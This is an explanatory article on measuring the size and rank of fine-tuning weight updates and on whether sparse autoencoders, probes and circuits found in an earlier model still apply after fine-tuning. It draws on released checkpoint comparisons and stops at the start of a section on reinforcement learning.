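# Does a small or low-rank fine-tuning update mean that earlier interpretability findings still hold?

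## What fine-tuning changes and what an interpretability finding depends on

Fine-tuning means training a language model further after its first, general training, usually on far less data and for a narrower purpose, such as following instructions, writing code or refusing dangerous requests. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model while it processes text. Each interpretability finding comes from one particular set of weights, and fine-tuning changes those weights. Researchers then have to decide whether findings from the earlier model still hold for the fine-tuned one or whether they must redo the work.

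Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little. A few strong directions stand out in the change, although many weaker ones together make up most of it. If this meant that the model's inner workings had stayed the same, a quick calculation on the weights could replace the slow work of rechecking every earlier finding.

### Weights, activations and the stages of training

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture, this vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update f(x) from the incoming vector x and adds it back, so the layer outputs x + f(x). Attention, one part of the layer, lets the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The model's activations are the values of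 these internal vectors on a given input.

Most of a model's computation is multiplying vectors by weight matrices, the grids of numbers that training adjusts. A matrix with d rows and k columns turns k input numbers into d output numbers, each a weighted sum of the inputs. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) measured seven matrices in each layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion weights, for a total of 168. Any single figure for a model's update is therefore an average over many separate updates.

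Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. What follows varies, but Olmo 3 makes a good worked example because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pretrained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. To get the 7-billion-parameter "Think" model, which reasons at length before answering, they then went through three further stages:

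- Supervised fine-tuning (also instruction tuning), on about 2.3 million prompts with example responses. The model learns to imitate the responses.
- Preference training, on 200,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The model learns to favour the better one. The method here was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without first training a separate model to score answers.
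- Reinforcement learning, on roughly 100,000 prompts. The model writes its own attempts, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. Where the task allows it, the reward comes from what *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as a deterministic, rule-based verifier, such as a check of a mathematical answer.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) defines safety tuning as training a model to recognise and refuse harmful requests. This training can be part of other stages. In Olmo 3, about 90,000 of the supervised prompts and 12,000 of the preference prompts come from safety datasets. Some developers also leave out stages. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), work on reasoning and agent models often skips preference training. The earlier model in a comparison can therefore be a pretrained model or one that has already been through several of these stages.

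### The update and how to measure it

The update ΔW to a weight matrix is its fine-tuned value minus its earlier value. Suppose a 2×2 matrix W has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 4.2). Then ΔW has the rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2).

The usual measure of a matrix's overall size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For ΔW the squares add up to 0.10, so the norm is about 0.32. For W they add up to 25, so the norm is 5. The relative update size is the norm of ΔW divided by the norm of W, here about 6 percent.

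The singular values of ΔW describe how the update is spread across directions, which the norm does not. Multiplying ΔW by the input (1, 1) gives (0.3, 0.3), which points in the same direction and is 0.3 times as long. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.1, −0.1), which also keeps its direction and is 0.1 times as long. The factors 0.3 and 0.1 are the singular values. Any matrix can be split this way into pairs of an input direction and an output direction, with a singular value that gives the strength of each pair. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. In this example each output direction matches its input direction, but in general they differ. The squares of the singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, here 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, so the stronger pair accounts for 90 percent of the update by this measure.

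The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. ΔW above has rank two. If all four of its entries were 0.15 instead, the input (1, 1) would still come out at 0.3 times its length, but (1, −1) would come out as zero, and the rank would be one. Small and low-rank are different properties, since multiplying this second matrix by a thousand would make it much larger but leave its rank at one.

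Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model with an update whose rank is limited in advance. The method, introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update, ΔW = BA. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the rank of the product cannot exceed r. The rank-one matrix in the last paragraph is such a product, with (0.15, 0.15) as the single column of B and (1, 1) as the single row of A. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, one can add BA to W and store the sum as an ordinary matrix.

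For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, LoRA at r = 4 trains about 98,000 entries in A and B instead of about 151 million. Hu and colleagues chose this form because they hypothesised that the change in weights during adaptation has a low "intrinsic rank", and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough even at GPT-3's width. This is evidence that a low-rank update can be enough to adapt a model, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning without the constraint would have produced one. LoRA also limits only the rank of the update, not its size.

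### Three kinds of finding

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a learned dictionary for activations, based on the idea that an activation is roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions from a very large set. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, describes an encoder that turns the activation x into a long list of numbers, f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from the list, x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Each entry in the list corresponds to one latent, whose direction is a column of W_dec. The function σ sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, so most latents are inactive on any token. Training penalises both the squared error of the reconstruction and the number of active latents. The single-layer SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have from about 16,000 to a million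 latents, with a target of between 10 and 150 active on a token. Researchers then label a latent by looking at the text on which it is active; one in Google's demonstration responds to online scams and fraudulent emails.

Reusing an SAE on the fine-tuned model without retraining it works only if three conditions hold. First, the new activations must still lie close to subspaces spanned by small groups of decoder directions, or a few latents will no longer be enough to reconstruct them. Second, the latents must activate in the same contexts as before. Their thresholds stay fixed when the model changes, so even a uniform shift in the activations can push some latents above threshold and others below it. Third, the latents' labels must still be accurate, which low reconstruction error does not guarantee.

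A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts one property from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations on labelled inputs, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits a vector w and a number b so that, for an activation x, w·x + b is positive for one class and negative for the other. The vector w gives a direction in activation space. Researchers can also find a direction without a classifier, by subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other, and then steer the model by adding that direction to the residual stream. A probe depends on much less staying fixed than an SAE does, because it uses only one direction and one cut-off. Changes to the activations don't affect its output if they have no component along w. But if the property moves to another direction, the probe no longer detects it, even though the model may represent the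 property as clearly as before.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. The components can be attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer), whole layers or SAE latents. Researchers often find circuits by activation patching, where they replace the internal state at one place in the model with the state from a different run and check whether the output changes. For example, a circuit might have one head that locates a name in the text and a second that copies it to the end of the sentence. A circuit finding depends on the same components still doing the same jobs and the connections between them still carrying the signal. Components communicate through the residual stream, so a connection depends on a match between the direction in which one component writes and the direction that a later one reads. Updating the weights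 of either component can weaken that connection.

All three can also persist when the behaviour that made them interesting changes. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether models can tell true statements from false ones when the statements contain a negation. Probes picked out the true statements almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. Yet several of the pretrained models answered the question poorly, and post-training repaired their answers. The probe results alone would not have revealed this change. "The finding still holds" can mean that a tool still works or that a claim about how the model uses the information is still true, and evidence for the first is not necessarily evidence for the second.

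### The inference under test

Reuse matters because models keep changing and some interpretability tools take a lot of data and compute to build. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total, although McDougall and colleagues adapted the SAEs for the instruction-tuned models from those for the pretrained ones. Probes take far less to build. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) built each of four safety probes from at most 1,000 labelled examples. The greater worry with probes is that nobody will notice when they need retraining. Developers use probes like Duan's to flag harmful requests or deceptive intent in a running system, and often leave them unchanged when the underlying model gets a LoRA update or is compressed. Duan calls the assumption that the probe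 still measures the same thing an "implicit contract".

Such updates are routine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes post-training in production as an ongoing process in which preference data, safety policies and reward models are all under revision. After the first release of the openly documented Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

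The expectation that alignment changes the weights very little draws heavily on the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. They supported this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, after which human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. Altaf notes that if the hypothesis is true, one might expect alignment to change the weights in a small, structured way. That is a further inference, because the hypothesis itself includes no claim about weights. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" and "capabilities"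 precisely, which has let supporters and critics argue about different things.

Written out, the shortcut is a chain with two links:

1. If ΔW is small or low-rank, there is little representational drift, that is, little change in the model's activations on the same inputs.
2. If there is little drift, the finding still holds.

For a single matrix, a fine-tuning update adds ΔW x to the old output, and the length of this addition is at most the largest singular value of ΔW times the length of x. But fine-tuning changes many matrices at once, and each layer reads a residual stream that earlier layers have already altered. An SAE, a probe and a circuit also depend on different parts of the model, so the same amount of drift can invalidate one and leave another intact.

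The links also need different evidence. Comparing the change in weights with the change in activations tests the first. Running an old tool on the fine-tuned model and measuring the activation drift tests the second. A small update and a probe that still works don't show that the drift was small, because the activations may have changed a lot in directions the probe doesn't measure.

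## How large fine-tuning updates are

Whether an update counts as small depends on how it is measured. The usual measure is relative update size, which is about 1 to 13 percent for most released instruction-tuned models. Most of this change seems to come from supervised fine-tuning, and very little from the preference training and reinforcement learning that follow.

### Relative size and cosine

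A second measure, the cosine, treats each matrix as one long list of numbers. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two matrices' norms. It equals 1 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other and is close to 0 if they are unrelated. For the 6 percent update in the earlier 2×2 example, the cosine is 0.9996.

The two measures are linked. If c is the cosine and the fine-tuned matrix has s times the norm of the earlier one, then

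(relative update size)² = 1 + s² − 2sc.

When the norm stays the same (s = 1), a 1 percent update gives a cosine of 0.99995 and a 10 percent update gives 0.995. A cosine above 0.99 therefore still allows updates of up to 14 percent. Cosine also ignores scaling, so doubling every weight is a 100 percent update with a cosine of exactly 1. Relative update size reflects the doubling, but doesn't show whether the matrix changed in scale or direction.

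Neither measure shows how much fine-tuning changes what a matrix does, because both measure only the distance between weights. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, shuffled the 8,960 hidden units in one layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately, and rearranged the matrices on both sides to match, so that the layer still computed the same function. The outputs changed by less than 0.00001, but the weights' cosine similarity with the instruction-tuned version fell from about 1 to 0.002. Fine-tuning doesn't shuffle units like this, so the measures are still usable for comparing a model with versions fine-tuned from it.

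### Sizes in released models

Altaf measured thirteen released pairs of checkpoints with up to 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of weights with exactly the same stored value in both checkpoints.

| Pair | Relative update size | Entries of ΔW that are exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M, base to instruct | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| SmolLM2-360M, base to instruct | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, base to instruct | 6.2% | 3.1% |
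| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to instruct | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base to instruct | 12.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 2.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 0.4% | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 89% | 0.2% |
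| Qwen2.5-1.5B to Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 0.1% |

Five of the seven base-to-instruct updates are between 6 and 9 percent. The number of parameters doesn't explain the spread. Qwen2.5-1.5B changed by 1.2 percent, while the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B and the larger Qwen3-8B both changed by about 8 percent.

Wang found a similar range in eight base-to-instruct pairs, from 0.6 percent for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6 percent for Llama-3.2-1B. Updates can vary just as much between releases from the same developer. The update was 14 percent in version 0.1 of Mistral-7B, compared with 0.6 percent in version 0.3, and 61 percent in Google's first 2-billion-parameter Gemma, compared with 4.9 percent in its successor. These figures are rough. Wang reports 0.6 percent for Mistral-7B-v0.3 in one table and 1.6 percent in another, and reports 4.5 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B,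 while Altaf reports 7.8 percent. Wang's averages include the small normalisation weights, which Altaf leaves out, and this may explain part of the difference between their Qwen2.5-0.5B figures. Altaf also leaves out the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), which changed by 13 percent in Qwen3-0.6B.

OLMo 2 1B, from the family that preceded Olmo 3, has public checkpoints for each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning changed its weights by 9.8 percent, and the total change from the base model to the final instruct model was within 0.1 percentage points of that. Wang suggests that heavier reinforcement learning from human feedback explains the large Llama-3.2 updates, but warns that the comparison mixes several causes. The OLMo 2 results suggest that supervised fine-tuning is the more likely cause.

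The size of an update also depends on how long training lasts. When Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on Python code, the norm of the update was 6.3 in a run of about 680 steps and 10.1 in a run of about 1,820. Updates can be the same size whether or not the model learned what the training was meant to teach. Altaf ran DPO once on real preference pairs and once with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of them. Both updates had a norm of 1.37, but on held-out pairs the first model preferred the better answer 65 percent of the time and the second 51 percent, which is about chance.

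To make the code and mathematics specialists, developers continued training the base models on far more data than instruction tuning uses, and the resulting updates are about as large as the original weights or larger. By the formula above, two unrelated matrices of equal norm would differ by 141 percent. The update for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is larger than that, so its weights must have grown in norm as well as changed direction. The argument that earlier findings still hold because the update is small therefore doesn't apply to models like these.

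### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

The OLMo stages differ in their data as well as their method, so they can't show that reinforcement learning itself makes small updates. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, ran a closer comparison. They fine-tuned two Qwen models with each method separately, using the same amount of data and the same number of steps. Their measure is the relative gap ratio:

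σ = Σ|W − W′| / (Σ|W| + Σ|W′|),

where W′ is the fine-tuned matrix. It adds up absolute values instead of squares and counts both models in the denominator, so its values are roughly half of what a ratio to W alone would give. They can't go side by side with the percentages above, but they do allow a comparison between the two methods:

| Model | σ after reinforcement learning | σ after supervised fine-tuning |
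|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.00143 | 0.00347 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.00136 | 0.00944 |

Supervised fine-tuning moved the weights 2.4 times as far as reinforcement learning did in the larger model and 6.9 times as far in the smaller one. Other comparisons mostly also found larger updates from supervised fine-tuning. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that updates from supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on another model's outputs) had norms 10 to 100 times those from reinforcement learning. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning moved a 4-billion-parameter model much less than the supervised stage before it. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) examined 29 transitions between training stages and found that supervised fine-tuning "often" had the larger relative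 update.

The main exception is *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), which compares versions of Qwen3-14B. The total change from reinforcement learning was slightly smaller than in one supervised version and about the same as in another. Reinforcement learning usually makes the smaller update, but the size of a particular update still has to be measured.

### Sparse updates and bf16 rounding

Several researchers have also reported that reinforcement learning leaves most individual weights exactly where they were. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released checkpoints from before and after this stage, counting preference methods such as DPO as reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights stayed the same, against 6 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights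 lay in nearly every matrix, so there was no untouched layer whose earlier findings would be safe. (Sparse also doesn't mean low-rank: these updates had almost full rank.)

One set of experiments suggests that the training data affects the size of the update more than the method does. A model needs to change less when it trains on text close to what it already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on answers sampled from the model itself left 91 percent of the weights unchanged, while DPO left only about 7 percent unchanged when the model had not first gone through supervised fine-tuning on similar data.

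These counts depend heavily on how computers store weights. Most released models use bf16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by keeping few digits. Very small changes disappear in it:

1. Between 0.015625 and 0.03125, bf16 has only 128 evenly spaced values, about 0.00012 apart. For larger weights the gaps are wider, and for smaller weights they are narrower.
2. A weight of 0.02 takes the nearest available value, 0.0200195. To reach the next one up, it has to move by more than half a gap, about 0.00006.
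3. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives a learning rate of about 0.000003 for reinforcement learning. One training step moves a weight by roughly that amount, which is 20 times too little to register.
4. If the training software keeps the weights only in bf16, it rounds after every step and the weight returns to where it was. A thousand steps in the same direction can leave no trace.
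5. If the software also keeps a copy in fp32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing, the steps add up there. But when the developer saves the final model in bf16, any weight whose total movement was too small still looks untouched.

Altaf encountered the fourth step in a first round of fine-tuning runs. With the weights in bf16, 77 to 98 percent of them never changed, and Altaf discarded the results as an artefact of rounding. With the weights in fp32, at most about 1 in 100,000 weights stayed the same.

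The table of released pairs is consistent with the fifth step. The share of update entries that are exactly zero is highest where the updates are smallest. It is 14 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 39 percent for OLMo's DPO stage and 52 percent for its reinforcement learning stage. The 0.0 percent for OLMo's supervised stage is uninformative because its base checkpoint is in fp32. Neighbouring bf16 values differ by 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the weight. As a rough estimate, if reinforcement learning had changed every OLMo weight at random, by an amount typical of a 0.3 percent update, rounding alone would have left about half of the stored values unchanged. Rounding could therefore explain the 52 percent without a special subnetwork.

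Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count but treated a weight as unchanged only if its stored bf16 value was identical before and after training. Mukherjee and colleagues had allowed a difference of up to 0.00001, so a weight below about 0.002 could move to the next bf16 value and still count as unchanged. Under the stricter rule, 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues had found the same contrast, though their figures for reinforcement learning tended to be higher. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more changes were large enough to alter the stored values, most of the sparsity disappeared.

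They don't think precision is the whole explanation. Their training software already accumulated changes in fp32, and five reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model, on different data, changed many of the same weights. In one layer's attention query matrix, an average of 58 percent of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with 43 percent expected by chance. Rounding could cause some of this overlap, since the gaps between representable values are narrower for small weights, which therefore register changes more easily in every run. But the changes also formed stripes along particular rows and columns, which are harder to explain by rounding.

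Other definitions of "changed" give very different results. *What Broke & Why* counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1 percent of the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor. By that rule, reinforcement learning changed no weights, even in a full fine-tune of a 14-billion-parameter model. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* reports that about 98 percent of weights changed in every version of Qwen3-14B, including the one trained with reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues found that 68.3 percent of weights were unchanged in a reinforcement-learning model built on Qwen3-14B-Base. These last two figures conflict unless they come from different pairs of checkpoints or different rules for counting a change.

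Weights that appear unchanged in a released bf16 model are unchanged in use, because the model runs on the stored values. But it's doubtful that we can infer from this that training selected a small subnetwork and left the rest alone. Much of the sparsity seems to be another sign that the update was small, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence that earlier findings still hold.

### Checking that one model descends from the other

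All of these measures assume that the fine-tuned model came from the checkpoint it is compared with. Altaf first checked this with the cosine, which was at least 0.99 for all seven base-to-instruct pairs and, once Altaf had the right base, for the OLMo stages. The specialists had lower cosines, from 0.20 to 0.60, but these are still clear evidence of descent, since two unrelated million-entry matrices would typically have a cosine of about 0.001.

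One comparison failed because the released OLMo 2 1B model from the supervised stage had a cosine of 0.00, over all 112 matrices, with the main released version of its supposed base. The two don't even share the same random initial weights. Altaf found the likely parent among the developers' intermediate checkpoints. It was the final checkpoint of the third of three late pretraining runs, and its cosine was 0.995. The final checkpoints of the other two runs reached 0.991, so the cosine alone barely distinguishes the candidates, but according to the documentation, the developers used only the third run for the 1B model. Altaf has not confirmed with the maintainers why the main version differs.

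The main version of the OLMo 2 1B base is not an ancestor of the fine-tuned model, so even a tiny update from the true base would be no reason to expect a probe or SAE built on the main version to transfer. Checking the cosine detects the wrong base with almost no compute. Rank measures miss it because the difference between the two unrelated checkpoints had about the same stable rank as the real fine-tuning update.

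## How many directions an update uses

Full fine-tuning changes a weight matrix in nearly every direction, but it changes a few directions much more than the rest. A measure that counts directions therefore gives a rank close to full, while a measure that depends on the strongest direction gives a much lower one. Both results are correct, though neither shows what the model learned. Much of the disagreement over whether updates are low-rank comes from comparing results from the two kinds of measure.

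### Why researchers expected low rank

The expectation goes back to an experiment on how few numbers one has to train. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, froze a pretrained model's weights θ₀ and trained only a short list z of d numbers. A fixed random projection P spread these numbers over all the weights:

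θ = θ₀ + Pz.

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that reaches 90 percent of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning gets 85 percent accuracy, the target is 76.5 percent. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, the intrinsic dimension was 207 on a paraphrase task with about 3,700 training examples and 774 on a task of matching equivalent questions with about 363,000 examples. Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, and the intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining went on.

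Intrinsic dimension is different from rank, though. Changing one entry of z adds a multiple of a fixed random matrix to each weight matrix. Random matrices normally have full rank, so an update with a single trainable number can have full rank. Conversely, a rank-one update to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has about 2,000 trainable numbers.

Hu and colleagues took inspiration from this work when they designed LoRA, but they limited the rank of the update instead of the number of trainable parameters. When they adapted the query and value matrices in GPT-3's attention layers, rank 1 scored 73.4 percent on turning questions into database queries, and rank 64 scored 73.5 percent. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 91.3 and 91.4 percent. But when they adapted only the query matrices, rank 1 scored 68.8 percent on the database task, and rank 4 scored 70.5 percent.

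To support their hypothesis that fine-tuning updates have a low "intrinsic rank", Hu and colleagues compared a rank-8 update with a rank-64 update in one layer. They found that the two updates shared roughly one strong direction, and thought the others might be mostly noise from training.

Even if a low-rank update is enough for a task, ordinary fine-tuning may not find one. Many different updates can give about the same score, and nothing in unconstrained training forces the result to be the one with the lowest rank. Comparing rank 8 with rank 64 can't settle this, because both were LoRA runs. Hu and colleagues also didn't expect a small rank to work for every task. They thought retraining the whole model could certainly do better if the new task were in a different language from the pretraining text. So if a developer fine-tuned without LoRA, someone has to measure the rank of the update.

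### Five ways to measure rank

Training almost never leaves a singular value at exactly zero, so strict rank is of little use here and researchers use softer measures. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of ΔW. The "energy" of an update is its squared Frobenius norm, Σσⱼ², and direction i accounts for the share pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ².

The table defines five measures and applies them to two invented updates with 100 directions each. The uneven update has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. In the even update all the singular values are equal.

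| Measure | Definition | Uneven update | Even update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 1% of σ₁ | 100 | 100 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 88 | 100 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k for which p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 81 | 90 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σpᵢ² | 3.9 | 100 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² = 1 / p₁ | 2.0 | 100 |

The uneven update has a total energy of 100 + 99 = 199, and the strong direction holds just over half of it. Its stable rank is 199/100, or about 2. Reaching 90 percent of the energy takes 81 directions, including the strong one and 80 of the weak ones. The effective rank stays high because it uses the singular values without squaring them, so the strong direction counts for only 10/109 of the total, or about 9 percent.

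All five measures ignore the size of the update, since doubling ΔW changes none of them. They differ in how much weight they give to the strongest directions. Altaf places three of them in or near a single family,

R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)).

R_α counts the nonzero directions at α = 0, equals the participation ratio at α = 2, and approaches the stable rank as α grows without limit. For any matrix, R_α falls or stays level as α rises, so an update's stable rank is expected to be lower than its threshold count. The more informative comparison is how far each value lies from the value for a matrix without structure.

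### Comparing updates with noise

A matrix of independent random numbers has no preferred directions, but its singular values still aren't equal. They spread from small values up to a fairly sharp upper edge. With m rows and n columns, its stable rank is close to

mn / (√m + √n)².

For a square matrix with 896 rows, noise alone would give a stable rank of 224, a quarter of the maximum, so a stable rank of 25 percent would not be evidence of structure. This baseline depends on the matrix's shape, and for a 4,864 by 896 matrix it is 49 percent.

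Altaf fine-tuned all the attention and MLP weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B in several ways and averaged each measure over the model's matrices. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. In the table, the "Top direction" column gives the share of energy in the strongest direction, and the other values are fractions of the maximum rank.

| Matrix | Top direction | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
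|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 4.2% | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia | 4.0% | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.365 | 0.093 |
| Python code | 3.8% | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.094 |
| Scrambled text | 9.0% | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 |
| DPO | 5.8% | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.536 | 0.295 | 0.053 |
| DPO, half the labels swapped | 5.7% | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.537 | 0.304 | 0.055 |
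| Noise | 0.6% | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 |
| Pretrained weights W | 2.2% | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 |

The instruction-tuning update has a stable rank 4.5 times lower than that of noise, but the two look similar when rank is measured by counting the singular values above 1 percent of the largest. By that count, the update has 97 percent of full rank and noise has 99.6 percent, which led Altaf to conclude at first that the update was almost random. The 1 percent threshold is arbitrary, and raising it to 10 percent lowers the count to 79 percent for the update but only to 96 percent for noise.

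However, the update isn't low-rank in the sense that a LoRA update is. On average, the strongest direction holds 4 percent of the energy, and it takes more than half of all directions to reach 90 percent. In the query matrices, which have 896 rows, the stable rank is about 29, compared with about 226 for noise. Altaf also cites Biderman and colleagues (2024), who found that full fine-tuning updates need 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank to hold 90 percent of their energy.

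The weak directions aren't all dispensable either. On the released Qwen3-0.6B, Altaf deleted the weakest 17 percent of the update's directions, which held 1.1 percent of its energy, and found no measurable change on 300 school mathematics problems. Keeping only the strongest directions, up to the stable rank, removed 59 percent of the energy and lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 59.3 percent. We can infer little from this drop about the very weakest directions, because the edit removed most of the update.

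A stable rank below the noise baseline doesn't show that an update is special, because the pretrained weights and the difference between the two unrelated OLMo checkpoints are also well below it. On average, the Qwen2.5-0.5B updates are also more concentrated than the pretrained weights, though in one type of MLP matrix the instruction-tuning update is about as concentrated as the weights.

The pattern holds in all thirteen released pairs. Their threshold counts are 91 to 99 percent, while their stable ranks are 1.6 to 27 times below noise. The most extreme values come from OLMo's tiny DPO and reinforcement-learning updates, where bf16 rounding is a concern. These pairs also show that a smaller update needn't have a lower rank. The instruct release of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the weights by 7.8 percent and has a stable rank of 0.280. The code specialist built on the same base changed them by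 89 percent but has a stable rank of 0.194. Someone judging by rank alone would rather reuse earlier findings on the code specialist, even though its weights changed eleven times as much.

### What rank says about the content of training

To test whether a low-rank update reflects a narrow, targeted change from instruction tuning, Altaf trained the same model on other kinds of text, with the same optimiser settings and number of tokens. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction data, Wikipedia and Python code gave almost identical stable ranks, and the differences were within the uncertainty across layers.

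On SmolLM2-360M, the stable rank did depend on the training data. It was 0.020 for Wikipedia, 0.025 for instructions and 0.034 for code, compared with 0.354 for noise. Repeating the runs with new seeds and new data samples changed these values by at most 0.0003. But instruction tuning fell between the two ordinary kinds of text, so an update's stable rank would not identify it as instruction tuning.

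With the number of tokens matched, the code runs took less than half as many training steps as the instruction runs, because Python files are long. Altaf therefore repeated the code runs with the steps matched, which required 2.5 to 2.7 times as many code tokens. This raised the stable rank to 0.114 on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.042 on SmolLM2-360M, further from the instruction-tuning values, so the amount of training also affects the shape of the update.

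Altaf also shuffled the words within each Wikipedia document, which left little to learn except how often words occur. Surprisingly, training on this scrambled text produced the most concentrated updates on both models, with a single direction holding 9 percent of the energy on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 21 percent on SmolLM2-360M. Altaf doesn't explain this result. A push towards frequent words doesn't account for the difference, because the strongest directions of the instruction and code updates also line up with word frequency in the later layers. It's hard to treat low rank as a sign that the model learned a precise lesson when nearly meaningless text gives the lowest rank.

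Preference training gave a similar result. The DPO run on real preferences had a stable rank of 0.053, and the run with half the labels swapped had a stable rank of 0.055, although only the model trained on real preferences learned them.

Two updates with the same rank can still use different directions, so Altaf also compared the directions. Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of each update and measured how much the spaces they span overlap. Identical spaces score 1 and random ones score 0.02 to 0.04. Two DPO runs with different seeds scored 0.28, and the real run scored 0.27 against the run with half its labels swapped. At least on this small model, which learned the preferences only modestly, almost nothing in the rank or the strongest directions came from learning them. The real and swapped runs did share the unswapped half of the pairs, so the control removes the preference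 signal but not everything else they have in common.

For other kinds of data, the directions were more informative than the rank. On SmolLM2-360M, two instruction-tuning runs with different seeds scored 0.51, but an instruction-tuning run and a Wikipedia run scored 0.13, even though their stable ranks differed by only 0.005.

The rank of an update tells us very little about what the model learned. A low-rank update can teach the model more than one narrow thing, and two updates of the same rank can change different things. For a probe or a circuit, the number of changed directions matters less than whether it uses them.

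### Conflicting reports on reinforcement learning

Published descriptions of reinforcement-learning updates seem to contradict one another, mostly because researchers measured different things. Some report that updates have nearly full rank, others say that one direction is responsible for almost all the benefit, and a study of a 32-billion-parameter code model found no low-rank structure in any type of matrix.

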